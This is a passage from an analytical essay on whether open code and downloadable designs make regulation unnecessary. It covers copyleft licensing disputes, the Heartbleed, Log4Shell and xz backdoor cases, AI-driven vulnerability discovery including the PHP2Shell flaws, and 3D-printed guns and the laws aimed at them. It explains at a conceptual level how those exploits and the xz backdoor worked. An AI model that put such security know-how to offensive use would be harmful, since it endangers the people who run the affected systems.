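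The $8.8 trillion estimate gets most of the attention, but it is closer to an upper limit, because if free software disappeared, most companies would buy a shared replacement rather than write their own. The finding that 5% of the developers produced 96% of that value is more relevant to the dispersal claim. Anyone may change this code, but a company can hire the small group of people who wrote most of what matters. In the Linux Foundation's 2017 count, developers known to be unpaid made only about 8% of the changes to the kernel.

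Moglen's history of the industry helps to explain why companies pay for software that their competitors can use. Free software greatly benefits a company that sells what people need alongside it. In the 1960s and much of the 1970s, IBM gave its customers programs with their source code because better programs sold more computers. Amazon now rents out computers that run Linux, and Google gives away Android and earns money from advertising and its app store.

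Such a company can also keep control of a free program by other means. Android's licences let a phone maker modify it, but Google's contracts barred makers that wanted its app store from selling phones with unapproved forks (independent versions started from a copy of the code). The European Commission fined Google about €4.3 billion in 2018, partly over those contracts. Phone makers needed a competition regulator to step in before they could use the right to fork that the licence had given them. The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) warned in December that "Freedom in Android is fading".

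Some activists now resent how much large companies have gained from free work. O'Brien (2026), in *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?*, complains that some of the world's largest companies used Markdown, a text format the activist Aaron Swartz helped create, in building proprietary AI models. The complaint is understandable, but the freedom to use software for any purpose includes purposes its author dislikes.

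### Programs that stay on the server

The second version of the GPL, from 1991, covers only copying, distribution and modification. Suppose a company improves Ana's program and runs it on its own servers. Customers send in data and get back results but never receive a copy of the program, so the company doesn't have to show anyone its improvements. Moglen had written that free riders were welcome in the commons because "defection is impossible". He was thinking of companies that ship software, but a company that runs it for customers can take from the commons without adding to it.

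The Free Software Foundation's answer was the Affero GPL (AGPL), whose current version dates from 2007. Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source code. Some well-known projects use the licence, including the social network software Mastodon, but most projects do not. When GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, counted licences in 2015, about 1% of licensed projects used the AGPL, while 45% used the MIT licence, which has no copyleft. Google forbids its employees to use AGPL code. Some vendors add their own conditions to the AGPL, such as a ban on removing advertising. Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) explains a clause meant to let users remove such conditions.

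The AGPL didn't satisfy companies that depended on a single program for their revenue. MongoDB, which develops a database of the same name, already used it, but a cloud provider could comply by publishing its changes to the database and still take MongoDB's hosting customers. In October 2018 MongoDB switched to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The SSPL requires anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the source code of everything used to run the service, including the backup and monitoring software. Large cloud providers were unlikely to do that, and Amazon instead launched a database that imitated MongoDB's interface with different code.

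MongoDB could switch to the SSPL because outside contributors had signed agreements giving it broad rights over their code. Nobody could do this to Linux, because thousands of people and companies own parts of it and would all have to agree. The search-software company Elastic adopted the SSPL in 2021 and the database company Redis did so in 2024, each offering it as one of two licences, but few others followed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, said the SSPL doesn't qualify. By May 2025 both Elastic and Redis had added the AGPL.

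The cloud providers had broken no rules. The companies that relicensed their software wanted the hosting business for themselves, and users of that software lost some permissions as a result.

### Televisions that refuse changes

Copyleft can also fail when a company does publish its source code. TiVo's video recorders ran Linux, and TiVo released its version of the code, but the recorders would run only software that carried the company's digital signature. Version 3 of the GPL, released in 2007, therefore requires makers of consumer products to supply the information an owner needs to install modified software. Torvalds disliked this rule and kept the Linux kernel on version 2, so most makers of Linux devices can ignore it.

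An American lawsuit is now testing what version 2 gives the people who buy such devices. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends copyleft, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and asked for the source code. It wanted to develop an operating system that doesn't track viewers for advertising. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* says Vizio, which Walmart now owns, tried and failed six times to supply the code. The Conservancy sued in California in October 2021. Its *Current Status of Vizio Case* says it asked only for the code, not for money.

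DLA Piper (2026) notes that copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases over this version of the GPL. The Conservancy is suing as a customer and argues that the licence is also a contract that benefits anyone who buys the product. That matters because few programmers have the time or money to sue a manufacturer, while a television has many buyers. Vizio replied that only copyright law applied. A federal judge disagreed in 2022 and sent the case back to the state court.

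In December 2025 the state court judge, Sandy Leal, tentatively ruled that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code. Later that month the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) decided a narrower question in Vizio's favour. The licence defines source code to include the scripts that control installation, but Leal held that this doesn't oblige Vizio to let owners reinstall software on a television and keep it working. She thought the drafters could easily have stated that requirement if they had intended it. She read the licence as providing the code for people to revise "for use in other applications".

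The Software Freedom Conservancy says that people will exaggerate the ruling and that owners are still entitled to the installation scripts. But owners who can't install the code can't do much with it on the television they bought. As heise online's *TV Software* points out, they also can't check whether the television runs the published code.

In February 2026 Leal left the main question to a jury, because the evidence about the licence's intent and scope was in dispute. The jury will also hear a second argument, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. A menu on the television offers the source code on request, and the Conservancy says one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. The trial was first set for January 2026 and then for 10 August, but nobody had reported a verdict by early December.

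Buyers have done better in Germany. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC-funded lawsuit gets software repair and reinstall for users of AVM routers* (2025) reports that a customer sued the router maker AVM over the right to repair and reinstall its software, and that AVM chose not to appeal. If the Vizio jury agrees that customers can sue, many more people will be able to enforce copyleft, though they will still have to go to court.

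### Who decides inside a project

Even when users can change a program, somebody has to decide which changes go into the version that everyone downloads. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill studied this kind of authority in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014). They wanted to test the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 "iron law" that democratic organisations fall under the control of a few leaders as they grow.

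Shaw and Hill studied the full editing histories of 683 wikis, websites that their readers can edit, hosted by the company Wikia. Each wiki had administrators with special powers, such as blocking users. As the wikis grew, they appointed new administrators less often, and the administrators worked more on the pages where the community sets its rules and undid experienced contributors' edits more often. On average, an early group kept the formal positions and used them against people who were not newcomers or vandals.

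The result is a good reason to doubt that open contribution produces shared control by itself, although wikis are not software projects and many of these were about games and television series. Some of the pattern could be harmless, since a large wiki may have settled its rules and need fewer new administrators, but it is hard to see the reversals of experienced editors' work as harmless.

### The right to leave

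Defenders of free software have a strong reply. The leaders of a free project can't lock anyone in, because unhappy users can fork it, copying the code and carrying on without them. Moglen quoted a 1998 Microsoft memo expressing concern that this freedom protected Linux from one of Microsoft's usual sales tactics. Customers who chose a small competitor had to fear that it would go out of business, but a Linux customer could always get the code from someone else.

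The database program Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. For 15 years anyone could use it under a very permissive licence. On 20 March 2024 the company behind it, also called Redis, announced that new versions would come under restrictive terms, including the SSPL. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last free version, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several of Redis's experienced developers joined it. Amazon soon offered Valkey to its customers for 20–33% less than its Redis service. In May 2025 Redis added the AGPL as an option for its new version.

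The threat of a fork can restrain a program's owner, and users of both programs are better off for it. Redis's chief executive, however, wrote that the change of licence had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community.

Valkey succeeded quickly because some of the largest companies had engineers to spare and money at stake. A fork needs people who understand the code, and Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's figures suggest that few people do. (AI models are harder to fork in this sense, since their developers rarely publish everything needed to train them again.) Small groups do sometimes manage it, and even the possibility of a fork may restrain a project's leaders. But although a Vizio owner has the same legal right as Amazon to fork Linux, the owner can't run the modified version on the television.

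## Public inspection of code as a substitute for regulation

Even people who can't run a modified version of the software on their television can read the Linux source code. Many supporters of open source think this makes software safe without an outside inspector, because somebody will notice each mistake and somebody will fix it.

### Raymond's law

The programmer Eric Raymond gave this idea its slogan in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who in 1991 sometimes released a new version of Linux more than once a day so that users could test it. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond explains that volunteers bring different tools and use the program in different ways, so a bug that baffles its author may be easy for one of a thousand strangers. Torvalds corrected him on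 one point, saying that the person who finds a bug often isn't the one who understands and fixes it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

Raymond was comparing ways of writing software, not arguing against regulation. But his law supports the claim that regulation is unnecessary, because if users reliably found and fixed every serious flaw, official inspectors would have none left to find. We can test whether users do this by looking at how long serious flaws survived in code that anyone could read, and who removed them.

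Suppose each reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that 500 reviewers all miss it is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%. With two reviewers, it is 98%. The chance of catching the flaw therefore depends on how many people read that part of the code, which can be as few as two even if the program has a billion users.

Reviewers may also share blind spots. If one flaw in ten is of a kind that none of them knows to look for, they will miss at least 10% of flaws, whether there are 500 reviewers or 50,000. The calculation also assumes that everyone who finds a flaw will help fix it, but a criminal or spy agency that finds one first will probably keep it secret.

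### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

| Case | Time in released code | Who maintained the program | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL | Two years, 2012–2014 | 11 developers, ten of them volunteers | A Google engineer and a Finnish security firm, separately |
| Log4Shell, in Log4j | Eight years, 2013–2021 | A small team of volunteers | A security researcher at Alibaba |
| The xz backdoor | Five weeks in 2024, after more than two years of preparation | One volunteer, later joined by the attacker | A Microsoft engineer looking into slow logins |

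OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts web connections. Its "heartbeat" feature lets one computer check that another is still there by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. CIO's *Why open source software isn't as secure as you think* (2014) recounts that Robin Seggelmann, the programmer who wrote the feature, left out a check on the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's private key. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* reports that the bug affected about 18% of encrypted websites.

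A second developer had reviewed Seggelmann's code and missed the mistake too. A specialist surely has a better than 1% chance of spotting such a mistake, but this review was still much closer to the case with two reviewers than to the one with 500. OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations at the time. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a post on a Columbia University security blog, rejected the idea that open code is inherently safer and argued that what matters "is that people really look".

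The flaw in Log4j, which keeps records of what Java programs do, was in its design. In 2013 its developers accepted a contribution that let a log message fetch information from another computer. Programs often log whatever their users type, so an attacker could type a specially formatted address into a login form or a Minecraft chat, and Log4j would fetch code from that address and run it. The feature worked as its author had intended, so checking the code for slips would not have helped. Two researchers described this type of attack at a security conference in 2016, but nobody reported it in Log4j for another five years. The delay seems to have come more from readers overlooking the same risk than from too few people reading the code.

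In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to xz, a compression program that Lasse Collin maintained without pay. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to accept help. He eventually let Tan publish new versions. In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in a new version and released it. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on a great many Linux servers.

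Reading the public code would probably not have revealed the backdoor. Tan had disguised most of it as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release, which people rarely compare with the public code. Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings on 29 March, before the backdoor had spread much beyond test versions of Linux.

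### Did openness work?

Defenders of open source reply that outsiders could find these problems because the code was open. The Google engineer could read OpenSSL line by line without anyone's permission, and Freund could investigate a program he had never worked on. After Heartbleed, a defender argued on the blog mathbabe (2014) that public auditing had worked as intended. A reader answered that this was like saying the Titanic's lifeboats had worked. The defence is much stronger for xz, where Freund reported the backdoor before the attackers could make much use of it.

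*Are All Bugs Shallow?*, from the security company Mend, argues that Heartbleed didn't refute Raymond's law and blames the way open-source projects are maintained. But if every long-lived bug shows only that too few people were looking, no bug could ever count against the law. Raymond's own test was that without the law, a system as complex as Linux should at some point have collapsed. But Windows, whose source code Microsoft mostly keeps secret, hasn't collapsed either. His prediction that users would quickly identify almost every problem holds for busy projects but fails for neglected ones.

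Closed code has had serious failures too, so the famous failures of open code don't show which is safer. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to more than 200,000 computers through a flaw in Windows, whose source code is closed, and the NSA had known about the flaw for years. The security researcher Ross Anderson showed in 2002 that, on standard assumptions about how testing improves software, openness should help attackers and defenders equally. Suppose hiding the source code makes everybody ten times slower at finding flaws. The developer's testers will leave more flaws behind, enough for an attacker with the source code to find one in a tenth of the time. But the attacker doesn't have the source code and so works ten times slower, and the two effects cancel out. They no longer cancel out if one side looks harder than the other.

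The data fit this fairly well. In 2009 Guido Schryen compared the published vulnerabilities of 17 widely used open and closed programs and found no significant difference in severity. Companies can fix flaws in closed programs without telling anyone, however, so published lists may understate those programs' flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other people's software, found that Linux developers took 25 days on average to fix the ones it reported from 2019 to 2021, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. But Linux has thousands of paid contributors, so its speed may not be typical of projects like xz, which relied on Collin alone.

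### Europe regulates the seller

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, puts most of its duties on manufacturers that sell products containing software. A company that builds Log4j into a product will have to check the components it uses, fix flaws for a support period that is usually at least five years, and report any flaw it finds in a component to that component's maintainers. If it fails to do so, authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can therefore enforce security duties without requiring a licence to write code.

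Open-source groups had objected to an early draft that might have imposed the same duties on volunteers. The final law exempts people who publish free code non-commercially. It also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to programs meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some flaws and incidents, but authorities can't fine them.

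Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must notify a national incident team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates that stewards will use the same reporting system "once applicable". *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily before these duties began.

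The law's passage doesn't prove that it was needed, and three months of reporting is too short to show whether it helps. The reporting duty also covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so it excludes the thousands of flaws with no known use by attackers that AI systems were finding in 2026.

### AI does the reading

By mid-November 2026, the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws, had gained more than 100,000 entries that year, over twice the total for 2025. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review of Anthropic's findings by the security firm VulnCheck, attributes 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic and identifies two of the 442 that attackers had exploited. But Anthropic's models have reported tens of thousands of other possible flaws.

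AI has nearly given every program its 500 reviewers. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing to let selected companies and open-source groups use its Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) tracks those reports on a public dashboard, which showed the following figures for 2 November.

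| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models proposed | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

The biggest drop comes before any maintainer sees a report, because people first have to check whether each flaw is real. Anthropic still sent 3,225 of its reports without the outside review.

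VulnCheck's count of fixes is much lower, at 217. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed that the ledger showed 202 fixes in September, when the dashboard showed 421. Over the next two months or so, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and concluded that part of it holds and part misreads the figures. He also pointed out that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

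Even by the higher count, the backlog grew. In late May the dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. By November the share patched had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Many of these reports matter less than the totals suggest. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity and the maintainers only 51.3%. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* acknowledges that many of the findings the company had reported were duplicates of each other, which someone has to read before discarding.

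### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) describes the flaws as more than a decade old. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave half-prepared data behind. PHP would later treat the data as valid, which could let a stranger run code on the server.

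A PHP developer had seen signs of this flaw two years earlier. In 2024 Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a professional audit of PHP, which found 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. The developer came across the memory problem while fixing one of them. The security team drew up several repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes to a great many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus to choose a repair and couldn't reach it, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

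On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to take over a server through the same flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Fixing it became the Foundation's top priority. People worked through weekends, and the patch came out 71 days later. AI-assisted research therefore proved that the danger was real, which the 2024 discovery had not done.

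News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and that evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Whittaker judged that they had largely averted a wave of mass hacking, while Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because there would have been very little damage whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary.

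### Is repair now the limit?

Torvalds thought finding a bug was harder than fixing it. That was probably true of Heartbleed, which took two years to find and was fixed by adding one missing check. It was not true of the PHP memory flaw, and Anthropic's backlog suggests it is becoming less true in general.

Before anyone writes a patch, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" in its reporting. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) reports that between July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every vulnerability published. The team uses AI to sort and test reports, but a person makes each decision and writes or reviews each patch.

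AI may take over more of the patching. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on fixing six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The paper deliberately used hard cases, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so this is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do next year. Better code-writing would not have settled the argument among PHP's developers, though, because they already had several possible patches and disagreed about which users should bear the burden.

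Money helps with all of these jobs. According to Anthropic's first update on Glasswing, the security company Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies have paid engineers they can reassign. The PHP Foundation wrote that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the memory flaw full-time. PHP's users did correct the problem themselves, as the needlessness claim predicts, but they relied on paid staff, professional auditors and an initial audit funded by a government agency.

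A patch protects only the people who install it. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and in 2022 a US government review board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply security updates for the products they sell in Europe, but it won't require the owner of an old website to install them.

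## Guns made at home from downloaded files

Like a security patch, a gun file does nothing until somebody uses it, but using a gun file means making a physical object. Cody Wilson of Defense Distributed thought this extra step would not save gun control. In a 2013 VICE documentary, he called gun control "a fantasy". The Daily Wire quotes him as adding that it was unrealistic "to think you could ever control this technology".

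He was just as confident in 2018, when he briefly had the State Department's permission to publish. "You can adjust your politics to this reality," he says in On the Media's *The Battle Over 3-D Guns*. Goldhaber's *US Presidency* quotes his answer to the students who campaigned for new laws after the Parkland school shooting: "The internet will serve guns." But he didn't expect publication to "break the dam" and lead to mass uptake, according to Dezeen's *Downloadable files for 3D-printed guns to be made publicly accessible* (2018).

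| Date | Wilson's prediction | What should have happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | This "flimsy technology" will not soon bring open violence to the streets | Printed guns stay rare in crime for some years | True |
| 2013 | Nobody can control the technology | Gun laws stop affecting who has guns | False |
| 2018 | The files are public and "you cannot take them back" | People can still find the files, whatever courts decide | True |
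| 2018 | The debate is over | Legislators give up on regulating such guns | False |
| 2018 | The internet will supply guns despite any reform | People who can't legally buy a gun make one from a file | Partly true |
| 2018 | Publication will not cause mass uptake | Nearly all gun owners go on buying factory guns | True |

Opponents made bold predictions too. In May 2013 Senator Chuck Schumer of New York warned that any felon or terrorist could now open "a gun factory in their garage" and make weapons that no detector would find. Police have since raided quite a few home gun workshops, but no major attack has involved an undetectable gun. In 2018 the Wired journalist Andy Greenberg told On the Media that nobody had yet died from a printed gun, and that politicians and reporters had largely forgotten the subject.

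### The checks that disappear and the ones that remain

Most American gun laws apply to companies. A licensed manufacturer puts a serial number on each gun, and a licensed dealer runs a background check before selling it. If the police find the gun after a crime, they can trace the number from the manufacturer to the dealer to the first buyer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) explains that people who make guns at home bypass all of this, because they need no licence or dealer and the gun has no serial number.

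Printed guns still need ammunition, which people nearly always buy. American federal law requires no background check to buy it, but many countries require a licence. Most printed guns also need some metal parts. American law treats only one part of a gun as the firearm, so anyone can buy the other parts without a check, but a government could regulate more of those parts, as European countries do.

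Laws against possession apply no matter where a gun came from. Greenberg doubted that they would matter much, and asked who would catch somebody making a gun at home. The cases that Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, gave the committee suggest that police often find the workshop while investigating something else. In one case officers were investigating drugs and identity theft. In another they visited a man on probation for domestic violence and found a printer still running in his closet. These cases include only people who got caught, so we can't tell from them how many others are making guns.

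Investigators may also get better at linking seized printed guns to a common source. News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* describes an Australian study that found distinct chemical signatures in some printing materials. Matching these signatures would still be a poor substitute for a serial number that leads to a buyer.

### What the counts include

Most of the ghost guns that American police recovered up to 2023 came from kits of nearly finished factory parts, which a buyer can complete at home without downloading a file. Official counts usually combine kit guns with printed guns, so they are a poor measure of Wilson's success.

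| Who counted | What they counted | Figures | Printed guns separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal gun regulator (ATF) | Ghost guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing | About 1,600 in 2017, 19,000 in 2021 and 27,500 in 2023 | No |
| California police | Ghost guns linked to suspected crime | 3 in 2013, nearly 11,000 in 2021, then 37% fewer by 2025 | No |
| Los Angeles police | Ghost guns recovered | 1,921 in 2021, more than double the 2020 number | No |
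| Everytown, from 20 US cities | Printed guns recovered | Just over 30 in 2020, about 325 in 2024 | Yes |
| ATF | Devices that turn a gun into a machine gun | 658 in 2019, 5,816 in 2023 | No, printed and metal devices combined |

Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, notes that the federal report behind the national figures didn't specify how many of the guns were made with 3D printers. The national figures also rose partly because police reported more guns. A gun is counted only if police submit it for tracing, and they had little reason to submit guns without serial numbers until the ATF encouraged them to.

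The total from 2017 to 2023 was about 92,700 traces. News From The States reports that 1,692 of them were linked to homicide-related offences and 4,106 to other violent crimes, together about 6%. That is a lot of violence, but most of the guns were counted for other reasons, often because the police caught somebody possessing one.

Supporters of new laws often cite the growth in printed guns as a percentage. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026), from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, relies on the twenty-city data, which show an increase of nearly 1,000% in four years. This is accurate, but the number started very low, and 325 guns is about 16 per city in a year. The increase may also partly reflect officers learning to recognise printed guns. Twenty cities are a small part of the country, though, so the national number must be higher.

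The total number of ghost guns can fall while printed guns become more common. If a city recovers 970 kit guns and 30 printed ones, and three years later recovers 500 and 200, the total has fallen by 30% but the number of printed guns has risen almost sevenfold. Something like this may be happening in California. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) reports that ghost guns were 18.5% of the guns linked to crime there in 2021, and that the number of ghost guns fell by 23% over the next two years. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports a further drop of 17% in 2025. Police in the state still keep finding people with printers, including a San Jose teenager who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom.

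The teenager is a good example of what Wilson meant. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in December 2024, in which police think the killer used a printed gun, is probably another. But Americans already own about 434 million guns, and a criminal who wants one can usually steal it or get someone else to buy it. According to the same state figures, 42% of the guns that California police recovered and traced in 2025 came from dealers in other states. A printed gun gives most American criminals little they couldn't already get, which is roughly what Wilson said in 2012.

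### Where guns are hard to buy

The impossibility claim should be strongest in countries with strict gun laws, because a downloaded gun makes much more difference where other guns are hard to get. People in these countries have tried to make them. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura, who had printed guns and posted videos of them, to two years in prison. Rajan Basra, who studies terrorism at King's College London, counted at least nine cases in Europe and Australia between 2019 and mid-2022 in which extremists or paramilitaries made printed guns or tried to. In 2023 a Finnish court convicted members of a far-right group who had printed guns to prepare for a race war.

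Arrests have far outnumbered attacks. The best-known attack was in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, when a far-right gunman tried to enter a synagogue with homemade weapons, some with printed parts. He wanted to prove that such weapons worked, but they jammed repeatedly. He couldn't get through the door, but he killed two people nearby.

The designs then improved. In 2020 a man in Germany who called himself JStark released files for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun intended for people in countries where gun parts are hard to buy. German police identified him and searched his home in 2021. He died of a heart condition two days later, but his files are still online.

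Strict laws still seem to keep guns rare in these countries, though they never made it impossible to build one at home. If downloads had ended gun control, shootings should have become more common. In England and Wales, homicides by shooting have killed between about 20 and 35 people a year since 2013, with no upward trend. Japan usually has fewer than ten gun deaths a year. The former prime minister Shinzo Abe was murdered there in 2022 with a homemade gun, but the killer made it without a 3D printer.

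Several things could explain why so few people use the files. Making a gun that works takes time and some skill, and a failed attempt can injure the maker. In most of these countries, owning the finished gun can mean years in prison. Professional criminals in Europe already have smuggled and converted guns, which they trust more. We can't separate these explanations, but the second would mean that the law is deterring people as intended.

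Myanmar is the case that best supports Wilson's argument. After the army seized power in February 2021, thousands of people joined resistance groups that had very few guns, and some of the groups began printing JStark's design. The government would have shot anyone it caught, but it still couldn't stop them. For a while, some fighters had printed guns when they would otherwise have had a hunting rifle or nothing.

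The groups don't seem to have used the printed guns for long. Journalists and researchers who followed them describe the guns as a stopgap, useful mainly at short range and in ambushes to capture better weapons. As the groups captured rifles from the army or bought them from older rebel forces, they mostly stopped using the printed guns, although they kept printing parts for drones. Nobody has a reliable count of how many guns they printed. The episode supports the claim that a government can't stop determined people from making guns in territory it doesn't control, but it is weaker evidence about places with a working police force. It also suggests that even people who urgently need guns prefer factory ones.

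### The kit rule

The kit boom happened because sellers argued that an unfinished part was not yet a firearm, so they could post it to anybody without a serial number or a background check. In April 2022 the ATF adopted a rule that counts a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into one. Sellers of such kits now need a licence and must add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. Licensed dealers who take a homemade gun into stock, including a printed one, must also give it a serial number.

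The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, by seven votes to two. The Court reasoned, according to Barros Farrar in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, that the word "weapon" can cover "unfinished objects when their intended function is clear". Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the Court only had to find that some kits qualify, and sellers can still argue that particular products do not. President Trump had ordered a review of his predecessor's gun rules a month before the decision, but the Public Safety Committee still described the kit rule as current federal law in June 2026.

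The rule does little about guns that people make from scratch. The committee points out that anyone who may legally own a gun can still make one, and that an unlicensed person can still sell a homemade gun without a background check. Kits were easier to regulate because companies sold them. Los Angeles sued the largest kit seller, Polymer80. The company and its founders agreed in 2023 to pay $5 million, and it went out of business the following year.

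It is hard to say how much the rule achieved. California's count peaked in late 2021 and early 2022, before the state tightened its own law that summer and the rule took effect that August. Gun crime in general was also falling by then. Nationally, the number of traced ghost guns kept rising until at least 2023. Some delay is to be expected, because the rule didn't remove guns that people had already built.

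### What the states did in 2026

Six states tightened their laws on homemade guns in 2026, according to News From The States. Maine now requires these guns to have serial numbers, and Virginia bans making, selling or possessing guns that lack them. Colorado prohibits people from printing guns, unfinished gun parts, large magazines and rapid-fire devices. Washington's similar ban also covers the digital files. New Jersey, which already restricted distribution of the files, made it illegal for unlicensed people to possess them.

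New Jersey's ban on possessing the files looks like a direct challenge to Wilson's claim that nobody can take them back. The state can't find every copy, for the same reasons that applied to PGP, but if police search a suspect's computer for some other reason, the file alone can now support a charge.

New York became the sixth state when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 27 May as part of the state budget. *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* reports that police there will have to tell the state whenever they recover a printed gun, which should produce better figures than the ones above. The law also makes it a felony to make a ghost gun, or to distribute gun-printing code without the required licences, and its most unusual part concerns the printers.

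### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York will require new 3D printers to include software that compares the shape of each design with a library of known gun parts and refuses to print anything too similar. A group of experts first has to recommend standards. The requirement can't begin before 2029, and it will be delayed further if the group decides that the technology isn't ready. Once it takes effect, sellers would face a penalty of $5,000 for each printer sold without the software.

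3D printers are a plausible point of control, because companies make them and shops sell them. A crude version of this control already works for money. Many colour photocopiers and image-editing programs have blocked the copying of banknotes for more than twenty years. But they rely on a pattern that central banks put on their notes for the software to recognise, and people who design illegal guns are unlikely to add one to their designs.

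Critics think the software will miss guns. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the Public Safety Committee that it takes "very little skill" to change a design enough to evade detection, and that people could also modify a printer or build their own. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work" and is mostly a political statement. Julian Chultarsky, who works for Physna, a company that develops software for searching by shape, disagreed and said the technology is mature and ready to use.

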